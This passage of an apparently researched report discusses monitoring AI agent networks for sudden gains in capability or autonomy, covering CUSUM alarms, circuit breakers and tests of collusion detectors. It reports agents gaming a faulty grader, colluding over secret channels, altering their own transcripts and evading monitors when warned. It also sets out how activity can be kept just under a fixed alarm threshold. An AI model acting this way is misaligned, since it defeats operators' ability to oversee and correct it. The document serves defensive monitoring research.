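Raising the threshold from 3 to 8 makes false alarms about 160 times rarer, while the delay less than triples. A single-value limit with the same false alarm rate as the third row would take about 52 periods to detect the same rise. The tutorial *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. That guarantee assumes knowledge of how the indicator behaves before and after the change, which nobody has for a transition in an agent network.

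The length of a period matters as much as the threshold. With daily data and a threshold of 5, a false alarm comes about every two and a half years and detection takes ten days. The cheating in DeepMind's experiment took only 27 minutes, so a monitor would have needed data by the minute. With data that frequent, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every 16 hours. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces false alarms to about one every 13 days, and the monitor still detects a jump of three standard deviations within four minutes.

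In real logs, one day usually resembles the day before, which the table doesn't account for. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in what normally follows from the recent past. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) similarly applies CUSUM to "surprise", a measure of how unlikely an agent's behaviour is under a model fitted to healthy runs.

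Rules tuned on one system may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarms for declining performance in long dialogues on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM alarm caught 6 of 18 declining dialogues on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed. In ordinary dialogues, the decline began with the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. These were single conversations, and a network gives a monitor more data. But operators change models often enough that rules tuned on one model are likely to have the same problem in a network.

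One response is to adjust the threshold automatically. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives an update rule meant to settle the threshold at a level where the alarm sounds in a chosen share of normal periods. The printed rule appears to have its sign reversed, and would raise the threshold whenever the alarm stayed silent. Even with the sign corrected, if a real transition keeps the indicator high, the threshold climbs until alarms are as rare as before.

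### Why most alarms will be false

If transitions are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose one period in 1,000 contains a transition, and an alarm catches 95 per cent of transitions but also sounds in 5 per cent of the periods without one. In 100,000 periods, it catches 95 of the 100 transitions and sounds falsely in 4,995 of the other 99,900 periods. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are true.

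If two indicators each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal periods, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25 per cent of normal periods. It also reduces the share of transitions caught from 95 per cent to 90 per cent.

| Rule | Transitions caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 99.8% | 9.8% | 1% |
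| Both of two independent indicators | 90% | 0.25% | 27% |
| All of three independent indicators | 86% | 0.01% | 87% |
| Both of two, with a fifth of each one's false alarms caused by the same traffic surges | 90% | 1.2% | 7% |
| Both of two, with half caused by the same traffic surges | 90% | 2.6% | 3% |

The last two rows are probably closer to the results a monitor would get. Messages, payments, new links, new agents and new tools all increase when a network has more customers. A busy week that sets off one of these indicators will tend to set off the others too, so their agreement adds little evidence. Even when only a fifth of the false alarms have this common cause, the share of alarms that are true falls from 27 to 7 per cent.

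It would be better to adjust each indicator only for outside demand, such as the number of requests from people or the number of agents the operator has launched, than to divide it by total traffic. A transition may itself increase traffic, and dividing by the total would then hide part of the signal. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, a monitor could have adjusted for the new batches of agents that OpenAI launched by separating the messages due to those launches from the rest.

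Indicators from different families are more likely to make independent errors. For example, a surge of customers shouldn't make a group better than its best member at equal compute. But a rule that required both a capability gain and signs of autonomy would miss any transition that involved only one of them. It might well have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which showed autonomy without broad collective capability. A monitor could instead keep separate alarms for autonomy and capability, and require two signs of autonomy for the first and two of capability for the second.

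All these percentages depend on the assumed base rate, which nobody knows. If one period in 10,000 contained a transition, an alarm from two independent indicators would be right about 3.5 per cent of the time instead of 27 per cent. A monitor that watches 100 subgroups separately also has 100 chances of a false alarm in each period.

### From rate limits to a full pause

A true-alarm share of 2 per cent may be acceptable if responding to an alarm takes little effort and causes little disruption. With daily data, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent means about 18 false alarms a year. An analyst could check the logs that often, but shutting down the whole network each time would be too disruptive.

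Tomašev and colleagues propose a tiered response for networks of AI agents, modelled on the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to suspend trading when prices move too fast. The triggers include rapid growth in transactions between agents, one group monopolising resources, and an unusual rate of tool creation. The mildest responses raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can call a service. The most severe response pauses all non-essential activity across the network.

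They also propose capability caps for when the group may be getting stronger quickly. If one agent creates others at a high rate, or success on test tasks suddenly jumps, the system would quarantine the agents involved and restrict their resources. In an emergency, the operator could disable whole classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

Two of these triggers show why thresholds are hard to choose. Transaction frequency rises with ordinary demand, and the normal rate of tool creation keeps changing because agents already write many of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of tools published for the Model Context Protocol with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. An alarm based on the early 2025 figure would have been sounding continuously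 by early 2026.

An operator could match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that one indicator triggers a temporary rate limit, two a quarantine, and three a full pause. With three independent daily indicators like those in the table, any given one gives a false alarm about 18 times a year, any given pair does so on the same day about once a year, and all three do so about once in 22 years. If the false alarms share causes, they would coincide more often and trigger more mistaken quarantines and pauses.

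A pause also has to reach every agent. Reid and colleagues describe an operator shutting down a supervisor agent while the sub-agents it launched keep running unsupervised. They propose passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving every sub-agent a time limit. Tomašev and colleagues want operators to track every process that an agent has started or delegated.

The alarm system also needs a rule for restarting the network. Tomašev and colleagues would allow full operation to resume only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. If each of 18 false alarms a year caused a full pause and took two days to classify, the network would be idle for about a tenth of the year. Classification can be slow because it is hard to tell which agent caused a problem. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites a study of failed runs in which the best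 attempts identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 per cent.

### Agents that learn where the limit is

A fixed threshold stops working once agents adapt to it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any static limit, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions that would otherwise trip a circuit breaker. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or agents optimise for it.

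CUSUM is open to the same tactic. With an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of 5, a group that controlled its activity precisely could exceed the normal level by four standard deviations in one period. The sum would rise to 3.5, then fall back to zero over seven periods of normal activity. By repeating this cycle, the group could keep its average activity half a standard deviation above normal indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

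This can happen even if agents don't know the rule or intend to evade it. If a developer retrains or replaces agents that set off the alarm, the agents that remain will be those whose behaviour it misses. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal. They also describe a test for agents that behave differently when unobserved. In some runs, the tester tells the agent that nobody is monitoring it, then compares its behaviour with that in otherwise identical runs.

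As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose hidden metrics that change over time, much as auditors don't tell a company which transactions they will examine. They would withhold details of the monitoring system from every agent in the market. This makes evasion harder, since a group that doesn't know the limit has to stay well below it to be sure of avoiding detection.

Secret triggers make the alarm harder for outsiders to check, a drawback that Tomašev and colleagues do not discuss. Outside researchers can't calculate how often the alarm is wrong, a company whose agents have been paused can't easily show that the pause was a mistake, and the public can't tell whether an operator has quietly relaxed a limit that was costing it money. Tomašev and colleagues do warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the enforcement system and use it for their own ends. Secret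 rules would make this harder to notice. They recommend several independent overseers with authority to investigate and intervene, which would reduce the risk of capture if the overseers could see the rules.

An operator could preserve some openness by choosing its alarm threshold at random. It might publish its indicators and announce that it draws a new CUSUM threshold between 3 and 8 every week, with all values equally likely. A group that let its sum reach 4 each week would have a one-in-five chance of being caught in any one week and an 89 per cent chance over ten weeks. Outsiders could still calculate the average false alarm rate. If the operator deposited each week's threshold with an auditor in advance, the auditor could later check that the alarm had followed the rule.

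Changing the metrics themselves is harder because a new metric has no history from which to estimate a baseline. A monitor can avoid this problem by recording many indicators continuously and changing only which ones trigger a response.

### Who can see what

The rules so far assume that someone can observe the whole network. How much of it they can actually observe depends on whether the agents are in a single organisation, on a shared platform or on the open internet, the three situations Reid and colleagues describe.

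| Observer | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that runs every agent | Messages, tool calls, written reasoning, compute use | Channels that agents have improvised, until someone looks for them |
| A platform operator | Transactions between all participants on the platform | The reasoning and internal messages of each firm's agents |
| One firm on a shared platform | Its own agents and their dealings with outsiders | Dealings among other firms' agents |
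| Anyone on the open internet | Its own agents and public activity | Most private exchanges, and often who owns an agent |

A laboratory can observe its agents most closely, but it may have more data than its staff can read. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. Otherwise, reviewers start approving requests by reflex, and oversight can fail long before any visible accident.

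A platform operator may detect patterns that no participant intended. In one example from Reid and colleagues, several companies' sales agents each learn that undercutting a rival only starts a price war. Prices rise together although the agents exchange no messages. The platform operator can see the matching price rises, and each company can see only its own agent's reasoning. A monitor would be much more confident with both kinds of evidence, so Reid and colleagues suggest that platforms require participants to share monitoring data.

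A single firm sees much less. If a core consisted of ten agents, two from each of five firms, and every agent worked with every other, it would have 45 links. Each firm would see the link between its own two agents and their 16 links to other firms' agents, but none of the other 28. It would know that its agents had eight regular outside partners, but not that those partners also worked with one another.

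Firms could pool their records without revealing everything. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. If a random half of all agents belonged to participating firms, the shared record would cover about three quarters of the links between agents, including links where only one of the two agents belonged to a participating firm. But participation would not be random, because a firm with something to hide could stay out.

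Reid and colleagues call the early detection of concentrated capability in open environments an unsolved coordination problem. Platforms can map interactions because they sit between the participants, but no one is in that position on the open internet. Firms could voluntarily monitor together, draw statistical conclusions from partial records, or combine summaries from many deployments. These methods are all at an early stage, and it is unclear which institution would run them.

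Stopping such a network would be harder still. A failure may spread through model registries, identity providers and marketplaces, and no single operator can halt it. Reid and colleagues note that operators have no forum for coordinating and may lack legal protection if they interrupt other people's business. Even a correct alarm might therefore reach nobody with the power to respond.

### Automatic triggers or human judgement

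In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise caution about treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger responses. They observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify thresholds in advance, disagree about what it means when a system crosses them, and can't foresee the context in which they will have to respond. Sarma and colleagues see indicators as useful mainly for structuring continuing assessment and giving decision-makers a shared vocabulary.

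The same review recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. When a trigger is met, officials would have to reconsider their assumptions, but they would still decide what to do next. Sarma and colleagues also want monitors to track several imperfect indicators in real time and to look for sudden breaks as well as trends.

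Their historical evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. Governments may have done little as AI passed successive thresholds because the thresholds were poor, or because officials who haven't committed to act in advance tend to find reasons to wait. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar choice in June, when they advised that testing could continue despite the agents' message board. Under a rule fixed in advance to stop any test in which isolated agents make contact, the staff would not have had that choice.

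Much of the disagreement comes from the different decisions the two groups have in mind. Sarma and colleagues write mostly about national strategy, where officials have months to deliberate and a mistaken policy is hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues write about markets in which agents may act thousands of times before a person has read the alert. An hour-long rate limit does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so a machine can reasonably impose it. But a person should probably decide whether to shut down a network that hospitals or banks rely on, unless the danger is immediate.

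It is hard to decide what to do when an automatic limit expires before anyone has reviewed it. Lifting the limit would let a group of agents escape it by overwhelming their reviewers with alerts, but keeping it would let anyone who can trigger false alarms disrupt the network. A compromise would be to extend the limit automatically when the review queue is full, but require a second, independent indicator before tightening it.

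### What organisations had adopted by late 2026

Frontier laboratories already use capability thresholds for individual models. Sarma and colleagues report that many have committed to evaluating their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and that their frameworks require stronger protections when a model shows a specific dangerous capability. A threshold applied to one model at a time will not detect a capability that appears only when several models work together. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes, but the target does not specify what should trigger an alert.

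Companies mostly limit what their agents may do. For their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that few organisations deliberately built systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding tools that launch helper agents to work on parts of a task. Customer-facing agents usually had a narrow role, and often only one was active at a time. These restrictions reduce the need for a network-wide alarm, but they don't cover agents that interact by accident through shared documents, calendars or code.

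Some infrastructure for better visibility has begun to appear in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A monitor could use this information to separate agent activity from human demand, which would help with the traffic problem. However, a payment record doesn't show which other agents influenced the purchase.

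Reid and colleagues cite two government sources from 2026 on governing single agents, a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes intelligence partners. Their own report, which the Australian government commissioned and published, deals directly with groups of agents. It describes population-level monitoring and tiered circuit breakers as options, but doesn't prescribe any controls or commit the government to a course of action. They also say the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents in open environments does not yet exist.

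## Validating a monitor for an event not yet seen

Nobody has yet observed a transition to general capability or autonomy in an agent network that researchers agree on, and nobody can trigger one to test a monitor. A monitor's lead time and detection rate (the share of transitions it flags) are therefore unknown. For now, developers can only test monitors on substitutes, such as simulations, staged events and old incidents.

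An indicator can fail in three ways. It may measure something other than what its name suggests, as the number of solved problems did when DeepMind's agents exploited a faulty grader. It may measure the right thing but change too late to give warning. Or it may work on one network and fail on another with different models or tasks. Passing a test for one of these failures is little evidence against the other two. For example, synergy peaks before the transition in simulated magnets, but nobody has found that peak in language-model agents.

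| Test | Does the indicator measure the right thing? | Does it move before the event? | Does it work on new networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled records | Shows whether it depends on coordination | No evidence | No evidence |
| Coordination switched on by the researcher | Yes, for that kind of coordination | Only if the change is gradual | Only if repeated on several models |
| Simulation with a known threshold | Yes, within the simulation | Yes, within the simulation | No evidence |
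| Events planted in live traffic | Yes, for events like those planted | Only if the change is gradual | Only for the network tested |
| Replay of past incidents | Partly | Yes, for a few cases | Little evidence |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Partly | Yes, for small changes | Yes, as networks change |

### Removing coordination and switching it on

Shuffling the records, as in Riedl's guessing game, is the easiest test to run. It needs no new data and compares each network's records with a shuffled version of them, but it can't show whether the coordination matters.

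The records being compared also have to be equally long. Riedl's games ended when a group won, so successful groups left shorter records, and short records tend to inflate estimates of shared information. Riedl therefore repeated the analysis using only the first 10 or 15 rounds of each game. A monitor that compares a busy network with a quiet one needs a similar correction.

Researchers can also create coordination in some groups but not others, as Riedl did with prompts. Changing the rules of communication is often cleaner, because a detector might respond to the words a prompt adds rather than to the coordination. HiddenBench already provides such a test, since the same agents did far better when they forwarded facts than when they shared conclusions. An indicator of changes in what a group can do should detect that difference.

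Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, opened a secret channel between two members of a group that was supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. They measured how much worse the group's result was than without collusion. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude on the channel, although nobody had told them to.

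Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A detector that reads only messages would get credit for catching collusion that never happened. Their published example of an unprompted message is also fairly innocent, since one agent claims a job and suggests that its partner take another. Opening a communication channel gives agents an opportunity to collude, but the researcher still has to check what each group did with it.

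### Simulations with a known threshold

Lead time can be measured exactly in a simulation. Puelma Touzel ran 2,500 simulated agents on three kinds of task and gradually strengthened the feedback between their actions and their records. Leader and follower roles appeared on one axis after another, near the feedback strengths the theory predicts. A researcher could run such a simulation hundreds of times, apply an alarm to each run and count the steps between the alarm and the crossing.

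Even in the simulation, the predicted threshold is approximate, because the formula ignores some variation between partners that shifts the point at which roles form. A more serious weakness is that the indicator and the simulation come from the same equations, so a successful prediction mainly confirms that the algebra and code are correct.

Deliberately breaking the theory's assumptions would be more informative. Some agents could misreport their records, others could share a memory, and the operator could change the router halfway through. An indicator that fails under these conditions will probably fail on real agents too, but one that passes still needs to be tested on language models.

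### Planting events in live traffic

Physicists had a similar problem before they first detected a gravitational wave in 2015. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a false signal to the detectors' output. The analysts found it and prepared a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was a test.

An operator could do the same with agents. Someone outside the monitoring team would add a few test agents to a live network and give them a hidden way to coordinate on something harmless, such as getting a particular colour chosen for a web page. That person would keep a sealed record of when the agents started. The analysts would know that such tests take place, but not when.

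A trial run under normal traffic and with a normal workload tests both the alarm and whether anybody acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using the message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If a trial had ended when somebody noticed the board, that sighting would have counted as a success.

Planted events can also involve real gains in capability. The operator could replace an orchestrator with a better one for a week and see whether the monitor detects the improvement. During every test, one person who knows about it must be able to stop the agents, and to stop the response before it disrupts customers. Tests shouldn't be so frequent that analysts assume every alarm is a drill.

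However, the physicists could use general relativity to predict what a real signal should look like. No comparable theory exists for agent networks, so a high detection rate applies only to the kinds of event that testers thought to plant.

### Replaying incidents and registering forecasts

In a replay, the monitor receives the log of a past incident an hour at a time, ending before the point where anyone discovered the problem. For the Hugging Face incident, the most useful part would be from the renewed contact on 8 July to the first commands on the company's servers on 11 July. The tester should mix this log with logs from ordinary runs of the same system, so that the analysts don't know which log contains the incident and the tester can count false alarms.

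Hindsight is hard to remove from a test on a past incident. Researchers now want to count messages between isolated agents partly because of this incident, so that indicator was practically designed to catch it. A language model trained after the reports came out may also recognise the incident. Archives contain only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, and they may lack the early stages. In this case, switching to a fresh repository erased the agents' first message board.

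Forecasts avoid hindsight because the monitor makes them before the outcome. Waiting for a transition would take too long, but the monitor can forecast smaller changes, such as a new stable role or a clear rise in the number of fields where the group outperforms its best member. Each week, it would record a probability for each change with an outside party.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade these forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a change occurs in 10 per cent of weeks, someone who always says "10 per cent" scores 0.09. An indicator improves the forecasts only if those based on it score lower than that.

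Acting on a forecast can make it look wrong, because an operator who responds to a warning may prevent the event. If the predicted change is low-risk, the operator could act on a random half of the warnings and compare the outcomes with those of the other half. Operators should not run this test on warnings of an attack, so forecasts of the most dangerous events will be the hardest to validate.

### What thirty successes prove

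If an alarm misses a share p of events, and the events are independent, the chance that it catches all n planted events is (1 − p)ⁿ. An alarm with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would catch all of 30 planted events about 4 per cent of the time. The table gives the highest miss rate consistent with each result, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Planted events | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
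| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of events gives nearly the same answer. The same rule applies to false alarms, so showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 quiet periods without an alarm.

Thirty events may also provide much less evidence if they are not independent. If the tester wrote five scripts and ran each six times, and the alarm either always or never catches a given script, the test has only five independent events. Even if the alarm catches all five, its miss rate could plausibly be as high as 45 per cent.

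### How well detectors find collusion

Detectors for secret collusion have had some of the most careful tests so far. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called NARCBench. In its main part, a committee of four agents chooses between two options, and in half of the runs some of them have private instructions to push the worse one. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), so it can work even when the agents' messages look innocent.

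Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random colluding group gets a higher score than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Rose and colleagues' probes reached 1.00 on the committees. But a detector needs a threshold to raise an alarm, and AUROC doesn't show how many events the detector will catch at a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

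The best method caught only 38 per cent of colluding groups, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, on six unfamiliar kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review. One method caught every colluding group in a card game in which two agents signalled to each other through table talk. These tests included only 36 and 20 honest runs respectively, so even if none of those runs had raised a false alarm, the actual false alarm rates could plausibly be as high as 8 and 14 per cent.

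In earlier tests of collusion probes, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To check for this, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built 2,500 committee episodes, some with agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

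The table shows how many of 1,000 attempts at collusion each detector caught before the committee voted. The false alarm rate was 1 per cent across 1,900 other episodes, which included the refusers.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% |
| Language model reading the discussion (better of two) | 25% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Probe trained on agents that freely chose to join or refuse, plus honest agents with other prompts | 45% |
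| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% |

The 86 per cent is less impressive than it looks. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A live version of the alarm usually sounded in the same round the instruction arrived. It would be useful against an outsider who secretly instructs agents, but it may miss agents that develop a plan by themselves, because they receive no such instruction.

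Probes trained on free choices are more relevant to autonomy. A probe trained only on agents with identical prompts could distinguish them only by their decisions, and it caught 19 per cent of attempts. Adding honest agents with other prompts to the training data raised this to 45 per cent. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help.

The time of scoring matters just as much. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 when scored after the vote, but caught nothing before it. Any test of an early-warning indicator therefore has to exclude all data from after the event, including summaries written later.

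Reading the messages more carefully would not have closed the gap. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier every member's public position in every round, and it caught 5 per cent of attempts. A comparison between a probe and a message reader is fair only if the messages contain evidence of collusion.

### Where tests need to be concentrated

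A monitor with a limited budget has to decide how strong its planted events should be. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, provide a model for this, although they wrote about evaluations of AI systems in general. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and define a sensitivity r(u), which describes how well the tests cover level u. If the system passes a threshold y* and reaches level y, the chance that no test has detected the crossing is

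exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the threshold is 5 and sensitivity is constant at 0.5, the chance that the monitor has not detected the crossing by level 10 is exp(−2.5), or about 8 per cent. The table shows the results when danger rises by one point per time step.

| Coverage | Crossing missed | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost never | 0.5 steps |
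| Weaker at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weaker up to level 6, very weak above | 40% | 1.27 steps |
| Threshold set above the well-covered levels | Over 80% | About 1 step |

Monitoring is much worse in the fourth row than in the second, even though the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps. The average falls because crossings that would have been detected late now go undetected and are left out of it. Any report of lead time therefore has to include the missed crossings.

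Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse, with very weak tests up to level 6, just past the threshold, and stronger tests above that level. The monitor then had little information about the approach to the threshold and detected the crossing about one step later. The researchers recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level and tests of more severe dangers. For agent networks, that means planting some events slightly stronger than anything seen so far and others far stronger.

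The model assumes that tests never give false positives and that danger has a single dimension. A network can gain capability without autonomy, so a monitor would need a separate curve for each. The model also leaves out the possibility that people dismiss a correct warning. Bova and colleagues list this as a separate problem and consider it common when a deadline is close.

### A full trial

A trial could start with 300 pairs of sandboxed networks. Both networks in a pair would have the same models, tasks, number of agents, traffic volume and compute budget. A coin toss would decide which one receives a planted transition, and the other would receive a change that looks similar but does not produce a transition.

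| Planted change | Matched change |
|---|---|
| An orchestrator that divides work better | A new orchestrator that divides it no better |
| A hidden channel that agents use to choose an unapproved target | The same channel, used for approved work |
| A secret goal that agents accept | The same goal, which agents refuse |
| Agents that recruit others to a plan of their own | The same number of new agents with ordinary jobs |

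The matched changes prevent an alarm from succeeding just by detecting that something is new. In Mohsin and Rahman's test, a classifier that used only message length, message count, speaking position and group size distinguished colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54.

The researchers would define the event before the trial. A capability transition might require the network to outscore its best member by 20 percentage points at equal compute in three fields, and an autonomy transition might require joint action on a goal that no person had approved. Both would be much narrower than a full-scale transition. An independent team would check whether and when each network met the definition, because a planted change doesn't always produce the event. In the committee test, 412 of the 1,000 attempts at collusion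 succeeded. Failed attempts should stay in the results under a separate heading, since a monitor should detect them too.

The speed of the change should also vary, with some networks changing overnight, some over a week and some over three months. An indicator based on growing fluctuations should do best on the slow changes, and the trial would measure how much worse it does on the fast ones.

The monitoring team would then fix its indicators, time windows and thresholds, and deposit them with an auditor. Mohsin and Rahman similarly published dated plans for their later experiments, stating what would count as success. In one plan, an AUROC of 0.75 or less without the instruction would confirm their main result. The AUROC was 0.746 on the code-review task, but two other models reached 0.774 and 0.797, and Mohsin and Rahman reported those two results as only partial confirmations. Without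 the plan, they could easily have moved the limit to 0.80.

For example, the alarm might sound in 240 of the 300 networks with a planted transition and in 6 of their 300 partners without one. The detection rate would then be 80 per cent, give or take 4.5 points, and the false alarm rate would be 2 per cent over the length of a trial. If 90 of the 240 alarms came after the transition was complete, only half of the 300 networks would have had a warning before that point. The report should also state how many warnings left enough time to respond, such as an hour for an automatic limit or a week for a decision by managers.

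The longer a trial runs, the more chances a monitor has to raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a method that limits this risk over the whole run. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the agents are colluding, at odds that give no expected profit if they are honest. If the agents are honest, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 per cent, however long the run lasts. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a large scale, and it works only if the monitor has an accurate model of how honest agents normally behave.

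That knowledge may not carry over to a new network, so the last stage would use models from another developer, new tasks and new group sizes. The researchers would hold these networks back until everything else was finished, then run them once. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between committees and code review, it still ranked groups almost perfectly, but a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produced rates of 2.5 and 4 per cent. The trial should therefore report results first at the original threshold, and then after adjusting it to honest traffic from the new networks.

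Such a trial is affordable for groups of ten or twenty small agents, but hardly for groups of 10,000, so its results would be least informative about very large networks.

### How a trial can still mislead

Planted events may differ from real ones in ways that nobody thinks to check. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on collusion that nobody had told the agents to attempt. Two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent appeared to collude in 229 of 480 rounds, though some agents may simply have judged badly. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

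Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on published episodes from the experiment that this set-up was based on, and it also did no better than chance. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 on those episodes because the agents discussed their collusion openly. In Rose and colleagues' version, agents put their collusion into words in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Reading messages was therefore enough in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

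The best protection is to plant events with different origins and develop the monitor without one of them. The events could come from an instruction, the agents' free choice, an incentive or a goal acquired through training. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probes on agents with trained-in goals after developing them on instructed agents. At its original threshold, the probe with the 86 per cent detection rate flagged every group with a trained-in goal, but also 21 to 28 per cent of the honest groups. The probe based on free choices raised no false alarms but caught 14 per cent of the groups with a trained-in goal.

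Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was examining their messages and activations, the detection rate fell from 87 to 71 per cent. It fell to 55 per cent when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. False alarms also almost disappeared, because all the scores had shifted down, and lowering the threshold recovered much of the loss. But the people running a monitor can make that correction only if they know that the agents suspect they are being monitored. The experiment did not include agents trained to evade the probe, and such agents could be much harder to catch.

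Logs are another weak point, since agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some of their own transcripts. A trial can measure how much tampering affects a monitor by damaging logs on purpose. The tester should try deleting 7 per cent of entries at random, and then the same number from the coordinators alone, because the first would hardly affect a count of messages but the second might hide the group completely. Adding a second record that the agents can't reach, such as network traffic stored elsewhere, would show how much of the lost information a monitor could recover.

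A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots and so add little to their own checks. In the committee test, all the agents ran on Qwen3-14B. A judge running on the same model caught 10 per cent of attempts, while one running on Mistral-Small-24B caught 25 per cent. The second judge was also larger, so the difference may not be due to sharing a model. Testing several monitors on agents from several developers would show whether monitors consistently do worse on agents that run on their own model.
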